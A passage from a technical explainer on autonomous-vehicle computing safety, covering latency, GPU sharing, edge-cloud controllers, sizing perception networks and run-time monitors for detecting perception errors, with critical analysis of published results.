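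The benefit would be smaller too. Xie and colleagues estimate 15% to 30% more battery life for robots whose computers use at least as much energy as their motors. The slow vehicle in Wan and colleagues' study uses 600 watts to drive and 175 to compute, so cutting the power for all its computing by 30% to 37% would extend its driving time by about 7% to 9%. An electric car that needs 15 kilowatts on the motorway would gain less than half a percent from the same cut, though its computer would need less cooling.

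### Managers that learn

CREATE's voltage control is a simple example of a learned manager, a component that adjusts voltage, task placement or redundancy while the system runs. Ranjbar and colleagues argue for such managers because designers otherwise have to provide for the worst case, which rarely occurs. For example, a computer that always runs everything twice wastes most of the duplicate computation on an empty road. Existing managers either do not adapt to changing conditions or need extensive measurements beforehand. A learned manager could improve with experience and perhaps predict a fault before it happens. In the FIT calculation, a good manager keeps the fault rate lowest when faults would be most dangerous.

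A bad manager does the reverse, and then nobody can treat the fractions in the calculation as independent. The manager is also a learned component, with the same problems as the network it protects. Ranjbar and colleagues note that engineers often cannot explain its decisions, that it uses extra time and energy, and that a wrong prediction can directly cause hazardous behaviour. It is meant to handle rare faults, but its training data contain few of them. Running the manager at full voltage, as CREATE does, protects it from some hardware errors but not from misjudging the situation.

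AFarePart's online mode repeats its search when accuracy drops by more than one percentage point, but a car on the road cannot measure its accuracy directly because nobody labels its camera images. The car could test its network on stored labelled images from time to time, but this would take computing time away from driving, and so would a new search with thousands of fault-injection runs.

A more practical design lets the manager select only settings that engineers have shown to be safe. A simple conventional circuit enforces a minimum voltage and a minimum level of redundancy, and returns to full protection if the manager stops responding or requests a setting outside the limits. Engineers then need the strictest assurance only for that circuit and the permitted settings, including rapid switching between them. This design saves less, because the minimum settings must be safe even when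 the manager's assessment of the situation is wrong.

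## How do delay and shared computing power affect safety?

A correct command can still cause a crash if it arrives too late. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 3 metres to the distance a car covers before it brakes. With 100 milliseconds of extra delay, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would otherwise have stopped just short of an obstacle hits it at about 23 km/h. Protection against hardware faults can add to the delay. In Wan and colleagues' tests, running Autoware twice added 183 milliseconds, which would add another 5.5 metres at this speed.

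### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

Sensor-to-actuator latency is the time between an event in front of the sensor and the response of the brakes or steering. It includes time spent on computing, queueing, sending messages and any encryption, as well as the wait for the next processing cycle. In Saito and colleagues' production computer, a pedestrian who steps out just after the shutter closes first appears in the next cycle, 100 milliseconds later. The planner's response may then take almost 400 milliseconds instead of the average 296, so a car at 30 metres per second travels almost 12 metres before the brakes receive a command.

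Engineers divide the permitted latency among the tasks in the chain and give each task a deadline, the latest time at which its result is acceptable. To prove that a task always meets its deadline, they need its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor for any input. They must also add the time it may spend waiting for other tasks.

On a simple processor, engineers can calculate a program's worst-case running time from the longest path through it. Modern processors make this much harder because the time for one instruction depends on what the chip did before. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe execution times with a long tail, where nearly all runs are fast and a few are much slower. A true upper limit is hard to find, even for a safety checker designed to need few resources. *An Empirical Analysis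 of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the average running time of such a checker on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, but reports that the worst case was prohibitively difficult to derive because the underlying messaging software was so dynamic.

Measurements alone give weak evidence about rare delays. If a task meets its deadline in every one of a million test runs, it may still, by the rule of three, miss up to three deadlines per million runs. At ten runs a second, that is about one miss every nine hours of driving. According to Xu and colleagues, industry often adds a safety margin, such as a 50% buffer, without a formal understanding of where the system becomes unsafe.

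### Why GPUs make this harder

A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of calculations at once, and several networks often share it. On many embedded chips, the GPU also shares its memory with the CPU, so a network may slow down when an unrelated program reads a lot of data, even if no other program is using the GPU. Heat can also slow a network, because a hot chip lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. A test on a cool bench can therefore miss the slowest runs.

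Scheduling also affects delay. Suppose a pedestrian detector takes 20 milliseconds on an idle GPU and a sign reader takes 60. If the GPU finishes one job before starting the next, the detector may have to wait for the sign reader and take 80 milliseconds. Giving the detector priority does not help if the sign reader has already started and the GPU cannot interrupt it. If engineers split the sign reader into 5-millisecond pieces, a detector with priority waits for at most one piece and finishes within 25 milliseconds.

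Partitioning instead gives each network its own part of the GPU. With half of the processing units, the detector might take 40 milliseconds, which is longer than it takes with the whole GPU, but it would no longer have to wait for the sign reader. Partitioning also wastes capacity when one half is idle. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson say that existing ways of sharing a GPU often sacrifice either deadlines or efficiency, and they present a partitioning mechanism that works across a whole system.

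*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three Nvidia mechanisms. Multi-Process Service lets several programs use the GPU at the same time and can limit each one's share. Multi-Instance GPU divides the hardware more strictly, including parts of the memory system. Green Contexts reserve chosen processing units for particular work. Reserving processing units alone does not stop two networks from competing for memory, so engineers still have to test each network while other programs load the memory as heavily as they can.

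### Large vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems add a vision-language model, a large network that takes in images and produces text, to interpret unusual scenes. The model produces one token, or word fragment, at a time, and normally has to read all its weights from memory for each one. A model with four billion 16-bit weights occupies 8 GB, so each token takes at least 40 milliseconds on a computer that reads about 200 GB per second, roughly the limit of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin. An answer of 50 tokens takes at least two seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres. Storing the weights in 4 bits reduces these minimums to half a second and 15 metres. Image processing and competition for memory add further delay.

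Designers therefore keep these models out of the fast control loop. *Risk-Adaptive Edge--Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car with a four-billion-parameter model on board and a larger one on remote servers. The control loop runs ten times a second without waiting for either model. The remote model has up to five seconds to respond, during which the car travels up to 55 metres at its cruising speed of 11 metres per second. The car then checks that the advice is still fresh and that the road geometry allows it.

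*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) likewise leaves control and safety enforcement to the car, which uses a cloud answer only if it arrives before the decision deadline. The researchers assume that a cloud answer received in time is more accurate than the car's own. Checking the deadline cannot confirm this, because a large model can return a wrong answer in time.

### Functions of different ASIL on one processor

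Functions with different safety requirements may also share a chip, which engineers call mixed criticality. Emergency braking may run alongside a parking display, because separate computers would need more space, money and power. ISO 26262 requires engineers either to develop all the software on the chip to the highest ASIL present or to show that the less critical functions cannot interfere with the more critical ones. For example, a parking display stuck in a loop must not use up the processor time reserved for braking.

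One common approach gives each critical task two time limits, one for normal runs and a cautious one for the worst case. Suppose that a braking task has a normal limit of 40 milliseconds and a worst-case limit of 80. A display task needs 50, and both must run every 100 milliseconds. Reserving 80 milliseconds for braking would bring the total to 130, which does not fit, so the scheduler reserves only 40, for a total of 90. If braking takes longer than 40 milliseconds, the scheduler suspends the display task and lets braking run for up to 80.

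This works well for a display, but a low ASIL does not mean that a function is expendable. An ASIL B warning light still has a safety requirement. If the scheduler suspends the light whenever the processor is busy, engineers have to show that the car remains safe without it, including in heavy traffic, when the processor may be busy.

### How many missed deadlines are acceptable?

A missed deadline is not always dangerous, because a controller can often correct the resulting error in its next run. In *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe a *weakly-hard* constraint, written (m, K), under which a task may miss its deadline in at most m of any K consecutive runs. This is stricter than limiting the average miss rate. An average limit of 10% would permit ten misses in a row after 90 timely runs, which the constraint (1, 10) forbids. At ten runs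 a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 30 metres on an old command during those ten misses.

Engineers also have to decide whether to repeat the last command or set it to zero after a missed deadline. Repeating the last steering angle may work in the middle of a long bend but steer the car off the road at the end of it. The scheduler must also either stop the late task or let it finish and skip the next run.

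Letting a controller miss some deadlines can improve control. Wang and colleagues point out that running a controller more often usually makes it more stable, but also increases the processor's load and may cause missed deadlines. Engineers can therefore look for the rate at which the benefit of fresher commands outweighs the harm from missed deadlines.

Xu and colleagues tested the limits of this on models of five systems, including a cruise control, a suspension and a small racing car. The controllers share a processor that can run only two of them in each 20-millisecond period, so on average a controller misses at least three periods in five. They limited how far each system could deviate from the path it would follow without any misses. Over 100 periods, a single controller has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of hits and misses, so they sampled patterns at random to find promising constraints.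 They then built a schedule that met those constraints and calculated its exact effect.

All five systems stayed within their limits. An older method that bounds every permitted pattern failed to find a schedule at its first setting. At the setting where it succeeded, it took 394 times as long as the new method. The final calculation covers two seconds from one starting state for each system, and uses a linear model without disturbances. It does not cover a gust of wind hitting the car or an unplanned delay adding to the planned misses.

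The acceptable deviation also depends on the surroundings. Forty centimetres may be harmless in a wide lane but cause a collision beside parked cars. Xu and colleagues propose setting a separate limit for each environment, using a simulated copy of the vehicle and its surroundings to find which delays are safe there.

### A fast estimate from the car and a better one from the cloud

Samarjit Chakraborty of the University of North Carolina and colleagues have developed two designs meant to keep the vehicle safe despite imperfect networks. The first, described by Zhu, Ganguli and colleagues in *Controllers for Edge-Cloud Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines a small network in the vehicle with a larger one in the cloud. Both receive the same sensor data. The small network responds sooner but is less accurate.

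Their controller divides each 20-millisecond period into three parts. For the first 5 milliseconds, it continues to use the previous command based on the cloud's estimate. It then uses a command based on the new local estimate until the new cloud estimate arrives at 15 milliseconds, and a command based on that for the rest of the period. The vehicle's next state is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + Γ₁·u_local(k) + Γ₂·u_cloud(k) + Γ₃·u_cloud(k−1)

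where A describes how the vehicle moves without a command, and each Γ describes the effect of one command during its part of the period. A standard optimisation method then chooses the controller's settings to keep both the deviations and the commands small.

The researchers tested this on a two-variable model of a one-tenth-scale racing car. They drew the relative estimation errors from bell curves with standard deviations of 30% for the local network and 20% for the cloud. For each design, they simulated 10,000 random trajectories of ten steps. The table gives the largest values they found:

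| Design | First state variable | Second state variable | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local network only | 51.1 | 229.9 | 326.0 |
| Cloud network only | 28.1 | 106.3 | 55.0 |
| Both | 22.7 | 89.1 | 141.3 |
| Both, with a slower local and faster cloud answer | 20.3 | 73.7 | 31.1 |
| No delay or error | 19.2 | 59.0 | 27.2 |

Using both networks kept the states closest to the ideal, but with the original delays it required a command 2.6 times as large as the one required with the cloud network alone. A real car may be unable to carry out such a command. Cutting the cloud network's response time to 9 milliseconds solved this problem in the simulation.

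The researchers' "reachable sets" are states sampled from 10,000 random trajectories. They do not enclose every possible state, and a larger sample would probably contain more extreme ones. The printed formulas for Γ also seem to contain a mistake, because their time intervals overlap as if two commands acted at once. The comparison between designs is therefore more useful than the exact values.

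It is also optimistic to assume that the cloud will answer within 15 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues describe a later version that allows longer delays. With a cloud delay of 20 milliseconds, the cloud network alone did slightly better than the combination, with a deviation score of 21.4 against 24.2 (lower is better). At 40 milliseconds, the combination was clearly better, scoring 24.9 against 42.7 for the cloud network alone.

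They also modelled a small Jetson Nano computer in the car and a desktop GPU in the cloud, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds over 5G. The combination scored 27.4, the cloud alone 41.0 and the Jetson alone 113.6. The local delay of 20 milliseconds appears to be calculated rather than measured, because dividing the neural network's 9.8 billion operations by the Jetson's peak speed of 472 billion per second gives nearly the same figure. Neural networks rarely run at a computer's peak speed in practice, so the true delay would probably be longer.

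### What if the cloud link fails?

Zhu and colleagues assume the cloud answers in every period and leave lost data to future work. If the answer does not arrive, the car has to keep using either an old cloud command or the rough local one. Neither matches the conditions the engineers designed the controller for, so they have to analyse this case separately.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, argue that a well-equipped cloud can be fast enough for time-critical control. This is a good answer to concerns about ordinary delay, but a faster server does not help a car in a tunnel without reception. Sharma and Srivastava describe a controller that switches between a less accurate local version and a more accurate cloud one as the network changes. For this to be safe, the car must detect the network change soon enough, and the local version must be able to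 take over in whatever state the car is in.

The earlier example of a car approaching a stopped truck shows what this requires. At 20 metres per second, the car provably stops in time if its distance estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres, but not if the error may reach 5. If the cloud provides the better estimate and the car's own network the worse one, the car is provably safe only while the link works. At 19 metres per second, however, the car provably stops in time even with an error of 5 metres, because it needs at most 30.1 metres to stop and has at least 33.1. Engineers can therefore choose a speed at which the local network is sufficient and use the cloud for better route choices or a smoother ride.

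Wang and colleagues describe an intersection without traffic lights, where a manager tells cars by radio when they may cross. They proved that two cars with conflicting routes never enter together, however long the messages take. Long delays can stop cars from getting through but cannot cause a collision between cars that follow the protocol.

### Sizing several networks on one GPU

The second design deals with networks that share a GPU in the car. Larger networks are usually more accurate, but the GPU cannot run the largest version of every one. Ranjbar and colleagues write the problem as

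minimise C(θ), subject to R_k(θ) ⊆ X_safe for every step k

where θ is the choice of network sizes, C(θ) is the cost in GPU time or memory, R_k(θ) is the reachable set at step k, and X_safe contains the states the engineers accept as safe. In other words, they look for the cheapest set of networks that still keeps the vehicle safe.

In *GPU Partitioning & Neural Architecture Sizing for Safety-Driven Sensing in Autonomous Systems*, Xu, Hobbs and colleagues solve the reverse problem by fixing a computing budget and looking for the networks that give the smallest reachable sets. With eight possible networks for each of five variables, checking all 32,768 combinations took 78 minutes. Their faster method calculates how sensitive the vehicle is to errors in each variable and divides the budget accordingly, which took 0.14 seconds per budget. In a smaller test with five possible networks per variable,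 11 of the faster method's 40 solutions were among the best possible trade-offs between computing power and reachable set size.

A small robot car that moves one metre per control step can serve as an example. Let y be its distance from the lane centre in metres and h its heading in radians. Its networks provide estimates ŷ and ĥ, and the car moves according to

y(k+1) = y(k) + h(k)

h(k+1) = h(k) − 0.5·ŷ(k) − ĥ(k)

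With perfect estimates, the matrix for one step is [1 1; −0.5 0]. Its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which one step can enlarge a deviation, is 1.460. A position estimate that is 20% too high changes the −0.5 to −0.6 and raises this value to 1.482. A heading estimate that is 20% too high changes the 0 to −0.2 and raises it to 1.500. Dividing each increase by 0.2 gives sensitivity scores of about 0.11 for position and 0.20 for heading.

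Suppose that a small network has an error of 20% and costs 1 unit, while a large one has an error of 5% and costs 3. The budget is 4 units, enough for one of each. The method multiplies each error by its sensitivity and adds the results:

- Large network for heading: 0.20 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.032
- Large network for position: 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.046

It therefore gives the large network to heading, and then calculates the reachable sets for this choice.

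The scores depend on the units, which is a serious weakness. If an engineer measures heading in degrees instead of radians, position becomes by far the more sensitive variable, although the car has not changed. Engineers should therefore scale the variables first, for example by dividing each by its largest safe deviation.

### The F1TENTH simulations

Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *Safety-Driven DNN Sizing for Vehicular CPS*, tested the idea in the simulator of F1TENTH, a platform for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Three networks used lidar data to estimate the track's width, the car's sideways position and its orientation. The sensitivity scores were 5.62 for width and position and 5.28 for orientation. The car started from 21 different states and drove for 12 seconds each time, trying to reach the centre of the track. The table shows its average deviation from the path it would have taken with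 perfect estimates:

| Network sizes | Largest network for width | Largest for position | Largest for orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 66 kB, two of 24 kB | 0.0531 | 0.0919 | 0.1494 |
| One of 192 kB, two of 24 kB | 0.0625 | 0.0716 | 0.0746 |
| One of 192 kB, two of 66 kB | 0.0582 | 0.0839 | 0.0863 |

Giving the largest network to width worked best every time, and giving it to orientation worked worst. Good allocation could also make up for a smaller total size. The car deviated less with 192 kB for width and 24 kB for each of the others (0.0625) than with 24 kB for width and 192 kB for each of the others (0.0686).

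But the experiment does not show that the sensitivity scores explain these results. Width and position had the same score, yet favouring width worked much better. The smallest of the width networks also had by far the largest error of the three small networks, and replacing it may have helped most for that reason alone.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that more total computing power improves safety, but their results contain exceptions. The best 114 kB combination beat every combination in the two larger groups in the table. Replacing a 24 kB orientation network with a 192 kB one, while keeping a large width network, raised the deviation from 0.0625 to 0.0736. This may be because errors in different estimates sometimes cancel, so correcting one of them makes the car's path worse.

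The study measured deviations but did not check whether every reachable set stays in a safe set, as the formula requires. It also leaves the trade-off between accuracy and delay to future work. The better choice of network can depend on the vehicle's speed. Suppose that a larger network reduces the distance error by 1 metre but takes 100 milliseconds longer. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1 metre in that time, so the two networks break even. The larger network is better below that speed and worse above it.

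Chakraborty and Hu apply the same general idea to pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computing power. When choosing what to remove, they consider the safety of the whole system as well as the network's accuracy.

### Do perception errors stay within known bounds?

A safe reachable set does not prove that the car is safe if the perception error can exceed the bound used to calculate the set. Xu and colleagues measured the errors of a distance-estimating network on 782 test images. The average relative error was 21% for the largest version and 43% for the smallest, and they used these averages as bounds. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 42% of them are larger in size than the average. The calculated sets can help compare networks, but they do not guarantee that the car stays inside them.

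The bell curves in the edge-cloud study place no limit on the size of an error. With a standard deviation of 20%, an error above 60% occurs in 0.27% of estimates. At 50 estimates a second, this would happen about every seven seconds if the errors were independent. Engineers can choose a wider bound, but this makes the reachable sets larger and may leave no network that both fits the available resources and satisfies the constraint. Conformal prediction can provide a bound instead, but that bound holds only with a stated probability.

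Some perception failures do not fit this description of errors. A network that misses a pedestrian gives no distance at all, rather than one that is 20% wrong. Engineers could treat short gaps in detection like missed deadlines and let the tracking software predict the pedestrian's position in the meantime. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves at most 0.45 metres during a gap of 0.3 seconds. Engineers would need evidence that gaps stay this short, which is hard to obtain because errors often persist from frame to frame. Tracking also cannot help with a pedestrian whom the network has never detected.

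## Can the car detect at run time that its network is wrong?

A run-time monitor signals when a network's output may be unsafe to use. Monitors catch some errors, but so far none catches nearly all of them without also rejecting many correct outputs. They differ mainly in what they observe, which may be the driving conditions, the image, the network's confidence, a second sensor, or how detected objects behave over time.

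### Checking the operational design domain

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign reader to show how a network can meet something it cannot handle. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training.

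A monitor of the operational design domain compares measured conditions with fixed limits. It can help only with the Chinese sign, for example by noticing that the car is in China. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. It checks that six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude are within permitted ranges, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. On a real aircraft, these numbers would come from other instruments, such as satellite navigation.

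A check like this takes almost no computing time, and engineers can verify it like other conventional code. But it covers only conditions the vehicle measures. The landing system's domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, which the monitor could not check because the dataset did not record the weather.

### A score for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version:

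1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a statistical curve, the beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Use a cut-off, such as 1%, to find the range outside which values are extreme.
4. During operation, compute the same four properties for each new image and reject the image if any of them is out of range.

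Suppose that 1% of the training images have a brightness below 0.25 and 1% have a brightness above 0.80. The monitor then rejects an image taken in glare, with a brightness of 0.86, even if its other properties are normal. With 2% excluded for each property, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training set. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, but these showed other runways, and some were taken from outside the permitted landing path.

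The method needs only simple calculations on the pixels and does not use the network. It does not check what the image shows, so it would probably accept an image of a horse on the motorway in normal daylight.

Other scores use the network's internal values. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which *CORE* (2026) describes, takes the list of numbers the network computes just before its answer and measures its distance to the k-th closest list from the training data. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. This method needs memory to store the training lists and time to search them. Another method, which needs less of both, draws boxes around groups of these lists and rejects any input whose list falls outside the boxes. Dario and colleagues put such methods in a separate category because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary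 one incorrectly.

### Why novelty and error need separate measurements

A network often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones wrongly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a classifier for small photographs. The classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% at double the brightness, and 37.9% at four times the brightness. Nobody can say objectively at what brightness the images become out-of-distribution.

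Suppose engineers treat images as novel once their brightness is doubled, and test equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images. A perfect novelty detector rejects every brightened image and accepts every ordinary one. It catches only 76% of the classifier's errors, because the rest occur on ordinary images. The classifier would have been right on 80% of the rejected images.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors for 27 datasets and two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no label for, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse when the images were distorted or deliberately manipulated. Real monitors also ranked differently when tested on detecting novelty than when tested on detecting errors, so the monitor that detects novelty best may not be the best choice for a car.

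The landing experiment measured errors directly. The runway detector made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The following percentages are calculated from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Four-property image score | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

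A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the first two monitors hardly helped on these images. The monitor of internal values is clearly better than chance. The evidence that the three monitors complement each other is weak. Dario and colleagues conclude that they do because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains, but three random monitors with the same individual catch rates would together have caught about 51% of the errors.

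The image score reacted much more strongly when the researchers degraded the images. With medium blur from a badly focused lens, it rejected every image. In medium fog, it caught 76% of the errors but also rejected 79% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider many rejections acceptable in such conditions because the conditions are rare, but they would not be acceptable for a car that is supposed to drive in fog.

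### Uncertainty estimates

A classifier usually ends by turning a score z for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If the network's scores for pedestrian, cyclist and post are 4, 1 and 0, the probability for pedestrian is 94%. A monitor can reject any answer whose highest probability falls below a threshold, which adds almost no computation. But the probabilities only compare the available classes with each other, so an object that belongs to none of them can still get 94%. *CORE* points out that scores based on the final output cannot detect unfamiliar inputs of this kind.

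An ensemble gives a better estimate by running several separately trained networks and measuring how much their answers differ. Five networks of the same size need about five times the computation of one. Another method runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off, which also multiplies the computation. Conformal prediction can turn such estimates into error bounds, as long as conditions match the calibration data.

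Missed objects are a particular problem because the network gives no confidence value for an object it has not detected. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether low confidence could warn of missed objects in a lidar detector. A frame with a missed object got a higher warning score than a frame without one in only 43.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the detector recognises with high confidence.

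### The Connected Dependability Cage

Comparing independent sensors can reveal errors that one network makes with full confidence. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, installed two monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3. One compares the object lists of a camera network and a lidar network, including each object's class, distance and size. It checks only a zone around the car, set by speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not cause an alarm. The hazard analysis determines which differences are permitted.

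The comparison takes little computation, but the car has to run a second perception network. If the car already uses both networks for driving, the check adds little computation.

In a car park in Clausthal, Germany, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it to no vehicle class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority of independent networks to confirm each object. With only two networks, the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which network is wrong. It also raises no alarm if both networks miss the same pedestrian.

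The other monitor looks for anomalies in the camera image. Aslam and colleagues describe one technique for this, an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large difference between the original and the copy indicates an anomaly. This monitor is itself a learned component and needs its own computing time, which they do not report.

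In the test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop and a recording. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recording, the car recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The repeat test used essentially the same scene, so it does not show that the network would recognise other people lying in other places. Losing the alarm would be dangerous if the monitor then classified similar scenes as familiar before the network could handle them.

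This first evaluation was qualitative. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. In the complete design, the system switches to a simpler perception method when the anomaly monitor raises an alarm. This method groups lidar points and fits shapes to them. The researchers did not test the switch.

### FAME and formal rules

Some errors break a rule that engineers can write down. If a tracked pedestrian appears to move 3 metres between two frames taken 100 milliseconds apart, the implied speed is 30 metres per second, so the software has got the pedestrian's position wrong or mistaken one person for another.

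Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, a method for generating monitors from rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for values that change over time. One of their examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8))

Here G means "always", and F with a time range means "at some point within that range". Whenever the car is less than 30 metres from an object labelled as a pedestrian, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A program translates the rule into monitoring code that keeps a short history of the values.

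They tested a related rule on a camera-based detector in the CARLA simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames, so over 20 frames it could fail to do so in two. In one run, low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm.

The detector broke the requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the true rate is no more than 3.6% of such runs, with 95% confidence. It used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time and under 1 MB of memory. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that other checks also needed little computing time in a driving simulation, taking 0.003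 milliseconds per step to check the current state and 0.075 milliseconds to look ahead.

The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about objects labelled as pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled as a statue. A simulator can check this rule, but a car on the road cannot, because it does not know which objects are real pedestrians. The car would need a second source of information, such as lidar or the object's movement.

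### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if unsafe errors are rare. Suppose a car processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one frame in 100,000 contains an unsafe error. The monitor catches 95% of these errors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other frames.

The car then meets 0.36 unsafe frames an hour, of which the monitor catches 0.34. It also raises about 36 false alarms an hour. The share of alarms that are real is

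0.34 / (0.34 + 36) = 0.9%

Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For that share to reach half, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one frame in 105,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the car responds. An extra check with another sensor 36 times an hour might be harmless, but 36 emergency stops an hour would make the car unusable and endanger the drivers behind it. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but that is too few runs to show that false alarms are rare enough. If each run lasted a minute, the result would be compatible with up to about two false alarms an hour. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show that they occur less than once in 1,000 hours.

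When the monitor in *TRIM* is set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also flags 75.9% of the frames without one, far above a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so only about 18% of the alarms would be real, hardly more than the 15% if the monitor flagged every frame. But many of these misses would not endanger anyone, because *TRIM* counts a frame as wrong if the detector misses a single road user, or misplaces one by more than 3 metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide.

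### Evidence from several frames

Most monitors evaluate each frame separately, but an object that gradually disappears behind a van may leave a pattern across several frames. Yatbaz and colleagues designed their monitor to use such patterns. For each frame, it computes five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for every channel in two of the detector's layers, which gives 1,920 numbers. A small network then processes the numbers from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds.

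On 6,019 frames from 150 recorded drives, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 75.9% at the 95% setting, compared with 81.8% when it used a single frame. The share of pairs in which the frame with a miss got the higher warning score rose only from 68.6% to 70.4%. The small network takes 0.159 milliseconds on a processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a powerful desktop graphics card. A car's computer would probably be slower. A version using three layers predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, perhaps because the detector often keeps missing the same object.

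A simpler method raises an alarm only if at least m of the last n frames are flagged. If an alarm requires three flagged frames in a row and the false flags in the previous example were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 28,000 hours.

But the low sun that causes a false flag in one frame is still there in the next. If each false flag has a 90% chance of repeating in the following frame, the 36 false flags an hour come in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames. Four-fifths of them last at least three frames, so the car still gets about three false alarms an hour. Similarly, a monitor that fails to flag a pedestrian the network has missed is likely to fail again in the next frame. Waiting for two more frames also takes 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

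*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested such alarm rules on a driving model that explains its plans in words. A language model with four billion parameters judged whether each planned path matched the explanation. Rules that missed fewer inconsistencies raised more false alarms, and the paper did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. The judge is also far slower than a formal rule, since a model of this size can take 40 milliseconds or more for each word fragment.

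Another approach limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole drive. With a false-flag rate of 0.1% and independent frames, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 frames is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead accumulates evidence against a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to show that the system stays in a safe region. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most a chosen value α. Engineers can also make early alarms harder to trigger. By step t of an episode with K steps, the bound is

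α · a^−(K−t)

With α = 5% and a = 1.05, the chance of a false alarm up to 20 steps before the end is at most 1.9%. As a tradeoff, the monitor may take longer to react to a real problem early on. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor may still miss some invalid certificates.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the network's internal values can fail for the same reason as the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such monitors detect unusual internal values rather than unusual inputs. If a network has never learned the feature that sets a new object apart, the object produces ordinary values and the monitor accepts it. For example, a camera network that does not use depth may compute much the same values for the picture of a car in the Clausthal test as for a real vehicle, so a monitor of those values might well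 have found nothing unusual. The lidar network did not have this weakness.

In the landing experiment, the runway detector and the monitor of its internal values failed together under the strongest image noise. The detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. One likely reason for the missed errors is that the monitor examines the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds none. The four-property image score, which does not depend on the detector, rejected every noisy image.

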